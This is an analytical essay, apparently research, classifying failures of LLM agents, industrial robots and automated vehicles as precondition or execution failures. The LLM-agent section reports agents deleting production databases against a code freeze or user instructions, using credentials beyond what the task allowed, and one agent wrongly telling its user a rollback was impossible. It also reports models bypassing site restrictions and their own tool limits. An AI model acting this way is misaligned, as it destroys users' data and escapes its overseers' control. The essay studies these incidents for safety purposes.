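unchecked authority (21) + instruction disregard (7)  = 28 of 72 = 39%
                              + wrong target (23)     = 51 of 72 = 71%
                              + goal overreach (10)   = 61 of 72 = 85%
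```

Instruction disregard is the clearest. If a user has forbidden changes and the agent makes one, permission was missing before the command ran.

Cases of unchecked authority are harder to classify as missing permission, because nobody had forbidden the step. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, coding agents used employees' accounts to push internal screenshots to public repositories. An employee's login makes publication possible, but it doesn't mean the employer has agreed to it, so permission was still missing. A sceptic could reply that an owner who hands over a login without conditions has given permission. On that view, only the seven cases of instruction disregard clearly lacked permission, and the share drops to 10%.

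"Wrong target" counts as a precondition failure because someone could check the identity of a database or folder before the agent acts on it. The label also covers wrong amounts and units, which can also be wrong before the agent acts, although they look more like clumsy execution. In one case, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet sent a stranger tokens worth about $441,000 instead of 4 units of the currency SOL. The transfer was a single command that contained the wrong amount, so someone could have refused it before the money moved.

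Goal overreach is the hardest category to defend as a precondition failure. An agent that leaves its scope acts without permission only if somebody had set that scope. If a tester had left the limits mostly unstated, the labeller may have added the precondition afterwards.

Of the remaining 11 incidents, two are prompt injections, which also count as precondition failures and would raise the share to 63 of 72, or 88%. The other nine must fall under untrusted component, fabrication, failure escalation or manipulation, but Wang and colleagues don't give the number in each category. Ten of the 72 incidents involved an attacker and only two were prompt injections, so malicious components probably account for many of the nine. The nine stay unclassified here because those numbers are missing and a tampered tool would be hard to classify anyway.

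The labels are also uncertain. A third model labelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels and chose the same root cause in 55 of them, for a kappa of 0.70. If all 17 disagreements were among the 51 incidents and all were really execution failures, the 71% would fall to 34 of 72, or 47%. The true effect is probably much smaller, because a swap between unchecked authority and wrong target does not change the 71%. It does change the 39%, so the most cautious figure is also the most sensitive to labelling.

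More seriously, the list of root causes favours precondition failures. Only fabrication and failure escalation clearly describe poor execution. No label fits an agent that had the right target and full permission but botched the command. A labeller would probably choose wrong target if the command hit the wrong files, and otherwise unchecked authority, which the guide reserves for incidents that fit nothing else. Some execution failures may therefore be counted in the two largest blocks. Because each incident is assigned only one root cause, nobody can recount the incidents that combine an unmet precondition with poor execution. The range of 71% to 85% is the most reasonable reading of the definitions, but it would be unwise to treat 39% as a firm minimum.

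Recoding the whole pool in the same way, with planted instructions included from the start, gives 117 of 199 (59%), then 142 (71%) and then 169 (85%). The last two percentages match those for the 72 by coincidence, because the incidents are very different. The most common unmet precondition in the pool is that an instruction came from someone entitled to give it, while in the wild it is that the agent had the right target. An organisation could not tell from the share alone which of these to check.

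### Five incidents, coded at both levels

Individual accounts show how the two levels of coding work in practice, and how much depends on details that a summary would leave out.

In the most familiar case, Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database in July 2025. Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, reports in *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* (2026) that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. When SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

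The deletion broke a code freeze, so at the step level it is a precondition failure. Wang and colleagues also note that development work and the live site shared a database, so a labeller could reasonably choose either instruction disregard or wrong target. If the task was to build an application, it was a legitimate job that went badly, and the incident is an execution failure at the task level. But Wang and colleagues say the task seemed to need a database change. If that change was the task, the freeze had already ruled it out, and the incident is a precondition failure at both levels.

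A better-documented case happened in February 2026 at the online course platform DataTalks.Club. The engineer responsible, Alexey Grigorev, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file". He wanted to add a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two apart, but sharing one setup would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

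Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build duplicates. He stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked the old file and replaced the current one with it. It then proposed to run `terraform destroy` because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool, and he let it go ahead. The command deleted the whole platform, including two and a half years of coursework and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

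The destroy command worked as designed, but its precondition was unmet. Grigorev had given permission to delete only the duplicates, and the state file listed more than those. At the step level this is a precondition failure, which Wang and colleagues label as wrong target. The trouble began several steps before the deletion, with a setup mistake on a new laptop that Fortune (2026) gives as the root cause. At the task level the same incident is an execution failure, because removing duplicates was a sensible job that the agent carried out badly. Grigorev could have refused the command but did not, because he also wrongly believed it would delete only the duplicates.

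In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found mismatched login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held both live data and the backups.

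When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself, and adds that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The coding relies on Crane's account that nobody had asked for a deletion, and on the loss itself, which shows that the volume held production data, rather than on the agent's explanation. Two preconditions, one of permission and one of fact, were therefore unmet when the agent sent the command, so the deletion is a precondition failure at the step level. At the task level the incident is an execution failure, because the routine job in staging was legitimate. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop it.

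The OpenClaw assistant's email deletions are a precondition failure at the step level and an execution failure at the task level. Sorting the inbox was a proper task, but the assistant executed it poorly by losing an instruction halfway through.

The last case is a group of incidents whose real-world impact Anthropic judged to be minimal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and systems, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web-fetching tool. In one example from IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions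 on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it had seen someone matching the description.

The tasks were ordinary, such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). Most of the cases fit a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model can't finish a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. These are precondition failures at the step level, since Claude lacked permission to run the commands, take the data or send the form, but they look like execution failures at the task level because a web search is a legitimate request.

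But the tests themselves were arguably precondition failures too. Anthropic thought that some of the incidents might not have happened if the test questions had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations afterwards. If such tests should never run on the live internet, these began in an unsuitable setting.

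| Incident | Step level | Task level |
|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Precondition failure (permission) | Execution failure, or precondition failure if the task was itself a change |
| DataTalks.Club | Precondition failure (fact and permission) | Execution failure |
| PocketOS | Precondition failure (fact and permission) | Execution failure |
| OpenClaw emails | Precondition failure (permission) | Execution failure |
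| Anthropic's report | Precondition failure (permission) | Execution failure, or precondition failure if the tests should not have used live sites |

The catalogue as a whole also shifts from mostly precondition failures at the step level to mostly execution failures at the task level. Wang and colleagues write that in all 62 incidents without an attacker, the agent did what its task asked for but missed an ordinary hazard. Those 62, or 86% of the 72 incidents, are therefore execution failures at the task level. Even if all ten incidents with an attacker were precondition failures, the share of precondition failures would be 14%, compared with 71% to 85% at the step level. Someone classifying the incidents could raise the task-level share by deciding that an agent with free access to live systems is unfit for any such job. That decision would require evidence of what the makers had designed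 each agent to do, which incident reports rarely include.

### The argument that these are failures of execution

Adversa AI interprets similar incidents in almost the opposite way. It sorted nine deletions and outages by mechanism and found that the intended action was usually correct and routine, such as clearing a cache. It attributes the damage to the details of the commands. Prove AI, another vendor, summarises the argument as "the failure happened during execution".

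The incidents give this reading real support:

- Google's coding tool Antigravity tried to clear a cache folder whose path contained spaces. The quotation marks around the path got lost on the way to the Windows command line, and the command that ran erased the whole D: drive.
- Claude Code, cleaning up an old project on a Mac, listed three folders to delete and then added `~/`, which stands for the user's home directory.
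- Claude Code ran a recursive delete from the top of another developer's file system. He had approved the command, but neither he nor the permission system had seen what it would expand to.
- Claude Code was working on a website's database with a tool called Prisma, which empties a temporary "shadow" database before using it. The agent had given the address of the live database as the shadow.
- Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and treated the attempt as a success. It then moved a set of files into the missing folder, and each file overwrote the one before.

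Adversa puts the first four in its largest group, a gap between what the model intended and what the computer did, and places Gemini CLI partly there. If all five are execution failures, only three of the nine are clearly precondition failures. One is the Replit deletion, and in another, Cursor deleted about 70 files after its user had written "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". In the third, Amazon's agent Kiro deleted and recreated a live system without the two-person approval that such changes normally require, although Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role rather than to AI. The ninth, in which Cursor emptied a developer's computer, is described in too little detail to classify.

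The disagreement is about how to describe an action. If Antigravity's action was "clear the cache", it began properly and went wrong, which is an execution failure, but if it was "erase drive D:", it never had permission, which is a precondition failure. Describing every action by its effect would make this distinction useless, because no execution failures would remain. Describing every action by the agent's intention is not much better, because an investigator can rarely establish the intention and a program that checks commands has no access to it.

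A workable compromise is to classify each incident by the command as the agent issued it, including the names and values it contained. The Prisma command contained the address of the live database, and the clean-up command on the Mac contained the home directory, so both had the wrong target before they ran. Gemini CLI's move command needed a destination folder that did not exist, which is a clear unmet precondition in the STRIPS sense. Antigravity's deletion is probably a true execution failure, if the agent wrote the full path and the loss of the quotation marks cut it short. The recursive delete remains unclassified because the log recorded the command's output but not the command.

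By this count, six of the nine incidents are precondition failures, one is an execution failure and two are unclear. Nine cases that a vendor chose for their drama are not enough to estimate a percentage, but they show that the catalogue's recoding of the 23 wrong-target incidents is open to dispute, because Adversa's argument applies mainly to those. If the argument holds for all 23, the catalogue's figure falls from 71% to 39%. It seems more likely to hold for a minority of them, because accounts such as Grigorev's describe a correctly formed command aimed at the wrong target.

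Adversa's remedy also fits the step-level reading. It recommends a start check, a control that inspects a command before it runs, blocks obvious disasters and pauses doubtful cases for confirmation. Adversa sells such a control, so its recommendation is weak evidence that these checks work, but it does suggest that the company thinks the time to intervene is before the command runs.

### A larger vendor count, and the incidents that become news

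The security company Cyera has published a larger collection. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 incidents relevant to businesses and found no attacker in 188 of them.

Like Wang and colleagues, Halamish and Tokarev find that agents do a good deal of harm without an attacker, but their numbers are too inconsistent to recode. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188, and they don't say whether they counted some incidents twice. They report 65 deletions in the text but 69 in the chart. Their collection also includes cases where robotaxis stopped and stranded their passengers, which belong with the vehicle incidents.

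Even consistent totals would not help much, because the categories mostly describe the damage. If we know only that an agent deleted a database, we can't tell whether it was the wrong database or whether the agent had permission. Halamish and Tokarev do say that almost all the deletions involved coding agents that ran destructive commands without a confirmation step. That is not enough to count them as precondition failures, because the preconditions could have been met even though nobody checked them.

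All these collections depend on what people choose to publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR adds that many public descriptions contain very little information, which makes the incidents hard to grade. Anthropic's and OpenAI's products also appear most often in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, in 53 and 50 incidents respectively. The researchers think this probably reflects how many users the companies have and how open those users are.

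This selection probably raises the share of precondition failures. Deleting the wrong database is a clear mistake that causes a sudden loss, so it is easy for the victim to report. If an agent edits the right files badly, a developer usually corrects the faulty code without telling anyone. Halamish and Tokarev expect their collection to undercount harm that leaves no trace, and the set of 72 incidents behind the 71% figure probably does too.

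## Industrial robots: death records, injury reports and compensation claims

Injuries from industrial robots enter the public record differently from the mistakes of LLM agents. A death at work results in a death certificate and often an official investigation, and an injured employee can file an insurance claim even if the accident gets no press coverage, so researchers have more routine accidents to study. But officials set up most of these records to count injuries, so a typical entry describes the injury and omits what the robot was doing just before it.

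### What the injury records contain

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 32 of the 41, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and in 24 someone was maintaining the robot at the time.

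The census has no code for robots, so Layne's count includes only deaths whose descriptions used one of his search words. He thinks he missed some deaths and suggests that searching for "manipulator" might have found more. He also treats his figure for maintenance as a minimum. The descriptions mention maintenance in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, but the census also gave its coders more space for descriptions from 2011.

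Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, report that a search for "robot" in OSHA's accident database, which goes back to 1984, returned 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used OSHA's severe injury reports and found 77 accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these, and the injuries were mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which mostly caused broken legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues also looked for patterns in what workers were doing and what set off each accident, and concluded that the reports need more structured and detailed narratives.

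Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues (2010), in *Safety of interactive robotics*, identified 25 severe robot accidents in Finnish national databases. In most of them, the robot crushed someone against a rigid object. This finding is useful to designers, because a person close to a robot has very little time to escape, but it doesn't distinguish precondition failures from execution failures, since either can end with someone crushed.

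The largest collection is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). Three reviewers read 2,399 insurance claims that matched the search words and kept 1,076. Most of the injuries were minor, with 85% of the claims involving only medical care or no more than a week off work. The two collections contain very different accidents, since only one Ohio claim included death benefits, whereas two-thirds of the accidents in the OSHA search were fatal.

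Each Ohio claim has a description of one to three sentences and no category for the cause. In 352 claims the reviewers could not tell whether the robot had power, and in 590 they could not tell whether it was in a cage. Nobody could recode the claims as precondition or execution failures, but they do support a rough estimate of external causes. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, accounts for 222 claims, and falls, slips and trips account for 114. Together these are 336 of the 1,076 claims (31%), and in most of them the robot's movement was probably unrelated to the injury.

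Another 202 claims involved a robot without power. Such a robot can't start a movement, although OSHA warns that an arm can still drop if a hydraulic line loses pressure. If none of these 202 claims were also falls or strains, the external share would be 538 of 1,076, or 50%. The recoded estimate of 31% to 50% is crude, because some falls may have happened when a robot knocked someone over. Still, external causes seem much more common here than among the deaths Layne studied, where at most nine of the 41 happened without a recorded strike from a moving robot. The share of precondition failures among robot accidents therefore depends heavily on whether the data include minor injuries.

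### Why "during maintenance" does not settle the category

Layne counted 24 deaths during maintenance, but that count doesn't show how many were precondition failures. Lockout/tagout requires workers to isolate a machine before they repair it, and the label "during maintenance" doesn't show whether anyone had isolated the robot, or even whether the robot caused the death. For example, Layne's rules would include a technician who fell from a height while repairing a robot. If the robot was properly locked, that death would have an external cause.

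Some repairs also need the power on. For these, OSHA says the robot should be in manual mode, and anyone programming it from inside its reach should keep its speed to 10 inches a second or less. If a technician followed the procedure but a fault developed in the controller while the arm was moving and made it lunge, this would be an execution failure during maintenance.

A better candidate is a death in which a robot moved under its own power into someone who was maintaining it. Layne doesn't give that number, but his totals limit it:

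```
at least:  24 + 32 - 41 = 15 of 41 = 37%
at most:   24 of 41                = 59%
```

Counting these deaths as precondition failures gives a share of 37% to 59%. This rule assumes that the robot started moving with a maintenance worker already in reach. It wrongly includes accidents like the lunging arm, and leaves out deaths in which someone started a robot while a colleague was inside for a reason other than maintenance. Some details in Layne support the assumption. Of the 17 deaths whose descriptions name the maintenance task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs are often quick, so a worker may be tempted to do them with the power on.

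### Recoding 369 accidents in Korea

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) gives the only large set of robot accidents sorted by cause. It uses government statistics and investigation reports to study 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 46% happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports a similar split in an early series of 36 injuries in Sweden, with 14 during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setting up.

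Most of the Korean accidents "in operation" happened outside routine production. Lee and colleagues describe workers who removed foreign material without properly stopping the robot, checked products, or dealt with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. A coder who treated maintenance as precondition failure and operation as execution failure would misclassify many of these accidents.

Lee and colleagues also gave each accident one direct cause, either an unsafe behaviour (237 accidents) or an unsafe condition (132). Those labels can be recoded, although the fit is loose:

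| Direct cause | Accidents | Recoded as |
|---|---|---|
| Access to dangerous places or parts | 148 | Precondition failure |
| Random operation by others | 13 | Precondition failure |
| Troubleshooting | 29 | Probably precondition failure |
| Excessive action or movement | 63 | Unclear |
| Maloperation | 35 | Unclear |
| Faulty correction, breakdown or failure | 26 | Mostly execution failure |
| Not named | 55 | Unclassified |

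The 55 are a remainder. The named behaviours add up to 224 rather than 237, and the named conditions to 90 rather than 132.

The cautious count includes only labels that describe someone entering a place that was unsafe to enter or starting a robot that was unsafe to start. "Random operation by others" fits well. Lee and colleagues trace it to poor communication, missing procedures and missing safety devices, which suggests that a colleague started the robot without knowing who was near it. "Access to dangerous places or parts" fits if the worker's entry counts as an action, since the robot must be safely stopped before anyone enters.

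"Troubleshooting" seems to be what Lee and colleagues elsewhere call "error correction without complete stop", though the label is too short to confirm this. If so, the workers in these 29 accidents began repairs before meeting the main precondition, a complete stop, and the accidents belong in the count as well.

"Excessive action or movement" could mean that a worker leaned too far into the machine, which resembles access to a dangerous place, or that a tired worker moved clumsily. Lee and colleagues link it to night shifts, fatigue and understaffing, which fits either reading. "Maloperation" covers both workers' mistakes and robot malfunctions, so it probably includes both precondition and execution failures. Breakdown is the clearest sign of an execution failure, but the category also includes "faulty correction", so some of its 26 workers may have been hurt while repairing a robot they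 had not isolated.

```
access (148) + operation by others (13)      = 161 of 369 = 44%
+ troubleshooting (29)                       = 190 of 369 = 51%
+ all unclear and unnamed (63 + 35 + 55)     = 343 of 369 = 93%
```

Under the most defensible recoding, precondition failures account for 44% to 51% of the accidents. The true share could be much higher, because 153 accidents have no label or one too vague to classify. Execution failures make up about 7% of the total if they include all 26 breakdown accidents. Lee and colleagues also report 12 accidents in which parts or tools came off a robot and hit workers. These may be execution failures too, but they come from a separate classification by type of injury and may already be among the 26, so they can't be added to that figure.

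Excluding unclear accidents and troubleshooting accidents would raise the share to 161 of 187, or 86%. That figure would be misleading because investigators can easily see that a worker was inside the fence, while a brief controller fault may leave no trace.

### A study that names the robot's error as well

*Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, a later study, has categories that better fit the split between precondition and execution failures. Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) read 262 accident reports line by line and recorded errors by both the worker and the robot. Of these reports, 200 (76%) came from the earlier Korean study by Lee's team, 54 from OSHA and 8 from a Google search, so agreement between the two studies would not be independent confirmation.

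Their main types of error can be matched to the split as follows:

| Error in the taxonomy | Category in the split |
|---|---|
| Inadequate lockout/tagout, or no power-off before maintenance | Precondition failure of the repair |
| Starting a robot by accident or without telling people nearby | Precondition failure of the start |
| Entering without permission or through a light curtain | Precondition failure of the entry |
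| Unexpected activation of the robot | Precondition failure if someone was in reach |
| Failed grip, detached part, or movement beyond the designed range | Execution failure |
| Wrong input on the hand-held control | Depends on what the command was |
| Misjudging whether the robot is active | None: it explains a failure rather than classifying it |
| No protective stop, or inadequate guarding | None: it describes a missing safeguard |

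A light curtain is a row of light beams that should stop the robot when someone breaks it. Guo and colleagues count the lack of a protective stop as a robot error because an international standard requires one. That label shows that nothing stopped the robot once a person was in danger, but not whether the robot started wrongly or moved wrongly, so it can't separate precondition failures from execution failures.

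Guo and colleagues don't give the number of accidents for each type in their taxonomy, which would have allowed a good recoding. They drew a network showing which errors occur together. The most common pair was inadequate lockout/tagout by the worker and a robot that could not detect a person and stop. In a typical case, someone enters the cell without locking out the robot, often because it looks inactive, and the robot doesn't detect them. "Misjudgment of the robot's operational status" appeared alongside nine different robot errors, which is more evidence that workers often mistake a waiting robot for a stopped one.

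### Whether the person walked in or the robot started up

The 44% figure for Korea depends on whether the coder classifies the worker's action or the robot's. If a worker steps into the path of a moving robot, the worker's entry has an unmet precondition, because the robot is not stopped. For the robot, this is a lapsed condition, because the cell was empty when its movement began. If the robot has paused and restarts after the worker enters, the robot's new movement has an unmet precondition.

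Sanderson and colleagues describe four deaths in Japan that show both patterns. A repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. Another man climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and the robot squeezed him to death. In both cases the robot was probably already moving. A third worker stood between a robot and an industrial planer and switched the robot back on before he had moved clear. The fourth was within reach of a welding robot when a colleague started it.

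The counts for LLM agents covered only what the agents did, so a similar count for robots would include only the robot's own movements. A worker's entry could also reasonably be counted as an action, as it would be in STPA, since an interlock on the gate could block it. If only the robot's movements count, the 13 Korean accidents in which someone else operated the robot (4%) are clear precondition failures. The 148 cases of access would divide between precondition failures and lapsed conditions in an unknown proportion, so precondition failures from these two labels could make up anywhere from 4% to 44% after recoding.

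The true figure is probably towards the top of that range. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) grouped 303 accident reports into seven recurring patterns and found that "unexpected activation" made up more than 60% of accidents. When an activation hurts someone, that person is generally already within reach, so it is a precondition failure for the robot as well as for the person. The study comes from some of the same universities as Guo's and may well use many of the same reports. It also grouped accidents by errors that tend to occur together, so the activation group might include accidents in which the robot never stopped. The 60% figure therefore can't serve as a second estimate of the share, but it suggests that accidents with restarting robots are common.

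A start check at the robot's controller can catch only the restarts, so catching a person walking in requires a check at the gate.

### Accidents with enough detail to code

OSHA's technical manual lists four example accidents with possible causes for each. Two are the accidents involving the cleaned light sensor and the worker pinned against a post. In another, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. In the remaining one, a robot carried out its program correctly during a programming session but made a movement the worker did not expect and hit them.

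| Accident | The robot's movement (step level) | The whole job (task level) |
|---|---|---|
| Light sensor | Precondition failure | Precondition failure: servicing in automatic mode |
| Power switch | Precondition failure | Precondition failure: servicing without an effective lockout |
| Programming session | Probably precondition failure | Unclear |
| Pinned against a post | Lapsed condition, or precondition failure if each program step counts | Precondition failure if guarding was required before production |

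The power switch case is the easiest to classify. The arm began to move with a hand in its way, and a proper lockout would have kept the power off. OSHA also says that turning on the power should not by itself make a robot move, so the machine should also have required a separate start command.

The programming accident is harder to classify because people are allowed to stand near a robot while they teach it a task, so the worker's presence alone was not an unmet precondition. The preconditions were that the worker stood clear of the robot's next movement and could stop it. OSHA suggests that the worker may not have known the program, seen well, or had an enabling device, a switch that someone must hold for the robot to move. Any of these would make a precondition failure likely, but they are only possible causes. If the worker had stood clear and then leaned into the robot's path, the accident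 would be a case of a lapsed condition.

None of the four OSHA examples looks like an execution failure, and at least two are still precondition failures when classified at the task level, whereas most of the LLM agent incidents became execution failures at that level. In a factory, lockout/tagout applies to the repair itself, so a worker who skips it has started the whole job wrongly. OSHA chose these examples for teaching, and four of them can't show how general this pattern is.

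The accident involving the post matches one that Sanderson and colleagues investigated for NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety. In July 1984, a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience entered the reach of a robot that was moving castings between machines. Nobody saw him go in. He had an air hose, so his coworkers thought he might have gone in to clean scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole", and he died five days later.

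The robot ran through 27 steps in about a minute. If the whole cycle is one action, it probably began with the area empty, and the man's death resulted from a condition that lapsed during the cycle. But each step lasted just over two seconds on average, and cleaning the floor would have kept him inside for longer than that, so the step that pinned him probably began while he was in reach. His death would be a precondition failure if the controller could have refused that step alone. Pausing there might have left the robot holding a casting, so it's arguable whether refusing the step would have left something half done, and the case belongs in the range.

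The robot then stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it was still being driven along its path. His colleagues could not free him with the first hand-held control they tried. Sanderson and colleagues suggest software that reverses the arm when it meets an obstacle, a safeguard that acts during execution. Decades later, Malm and colleagues similarly write that moving a robot away after a collision may save lives, but that under current practice robots are typically not allowed to make such movements without a person supervising.

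The company had installed the pole as a safeguard against an execution failure, to limit the arm if it moved erratically. The arm was moving as programmed when the robot crushed the operator in the narrow space the pole created.

Layne summarises three later investigations by state programmes that work with NIOSH. In one, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the victim. In another, a moulding machine began a cycle automatically while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools. In the third, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. All three can be coded as precondition failures for the robot, because each machine started moving while a person was within reach. According to Layne, nobody had properly powered down or locked out the robot in any of these cases or in the 1984 death.

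These investigations are detailed because a team visited the site or interviewed witnesses, but there are too few to estimate a share. Investigators in Washington State find new cases by searching injury data for keywords. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* calls for a standard classification that would make such cases easier to identify.

### The objection to "unsafe behaviour"

Lee and colleagues attribute 64% of the Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour. A critic could object that this blames workers for their employers' failure to install guards. If a robot has no fence, "access to a dangerous place" may mean only that someone walked across the factory floor.

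The 1984 death partly supports the objection. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the major factor "may have been the victim's behavior", since the operator had recently finished a training course that warned against entering while the robot was running. But they also measured an unguarded opening of 32 inches on one side of the work area and a gap of 19 inches on the other, with only horizontal rails between them. After the death, the company replaced the rails with a fence that covered the gaps. Neither the operator nor the managers had recognised the danger of the space between the robot and the pole.

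The Korean study contains similar evidence. Lee and colleagues examined three workplaces and their risk assessments. At two of the workplaces, no physical barrier separated the operator from a robot less than two metres away. This may have been acceptable, because some robots are designed to work that close to people. They concluded mainly that risk assessments should pay more attention to operators' psychology and personal traits, but a reader could just as easily conclude that the companies should review the barriers.

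Lee and colleagues use "unsafe behaviour" to describe only the last event before the injury. They trace it back to heavy workloads, tight deadlines, poor planning and missing safety devices, so they don't treat the worker's choice as the full explanation. Guards also can't stop every worker from going in. The operator who died in 1984 had gone inside before, and other employees had warned him about it. The Japanese repairman climbed over a fence.

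Safety researchers have long argued about whether "human error" explains an accident or only shows where an explanation should begin. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reviews how views of human error have evolved, while Guo and colleagues deliberately leave the debate aside. Someone classifying incidents as precondition or execution failures can partly do the same. Entering a live cell is the same precondition failure whether the worker ignored a warning or the company left a gap in the fence.

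The objection still matters for the count, because Lee and colleagues gave each accident a single direct cause. An accident with both a careless entry and a missing guard is counted under only one of them, so the totals don't show how many accidents had both. Guo and colleagues recorded both worker errors and missing safeguards, and found that they often occur together. They also concede that their reports contain nothing about failures by supervisors or managers, and that every robot error can be traced to design or management.

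Investigators in the Netherlands use a system called Storybuilder that does not force this choice. *A scientific approach to get a GRIP on practical robot safety*, by Steijn, van Oosterhout and van Gulijk, explains that Storybuilder contains about 26,000 workplace accidents of all kinds. For each failed safety barrier, investigators record whether it was missing, unused, unsupervised or badly maintained, and then why.

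Steijn and colleagues illustrate this with an invented accident. Workers glue a pallet to a warehouse vehicle so it can carry large packages. The pallet partly covers the collision sensor, which makes the vehicle stop at every corner. Someone tapes over the sensor, and the vehicle later runs into an employee. In Storybuilder, an investigator would record a barrier that existed but was not in use, a routine violation by the person who taped the sensor, and a conflict between safe and fast transport that led to the violation. A coder could classify the accident as a precondition failure, because the vehicle set off without a working collision sensor, and would still know that the cause was pressure to move packages quickly rather than the injured employee's carelessness.

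## Automated vehicles: mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls

US regulators require companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, including scrapes too minor to make the news. Researchers can therefore study ordinary crashes as well as dramatic ones, which is hard to do for LLM agents. But crash reports omit dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash, such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus. Investigations and recalls cover some of these incidents, and their split between precondition and execution failures is very different from that in crash reports.

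### What companies have to report

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting. The order applies only to the manufacturers and operators on its service list, and only to crashes they know about. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

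Automated driving systems and driver assistance have separate rules. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least within its operational design domain (the operating conditions it is designed for). Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to act. NHTSA treats Levels 3 to 5 on SAE's scale of 0 to 5 as automated driving. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system leaves its operating conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

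A company must consider reporting any crash on a public road if the system was running at some point in the 30 seconds beforehand. A system that switches off just before impact therefore still counts. So does a vehicle that contributed to a crash without touching anything, for example by braking in a way that made two other cars collide. Whether and when a report is due depends on the outcome:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
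|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | By the middle of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | By the middle of the next month, but only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

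The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists the other changes, which mostly reduce paperwork. For example, two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information. The threshold has a greater effect on the split between causes. If another driver hits a robotaxi and does $500 of damage, nobody has to report it, but if the robotaxi hits the other car, its operator must still file a report. The share of reports with an external cause should therefore fall after June 2025 even if driving doesn't change.

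The report form still includes a question about whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain when the incident happened. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the answer confidential, along with the software version and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) objected to this in a comment to the agency, arguing that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret.

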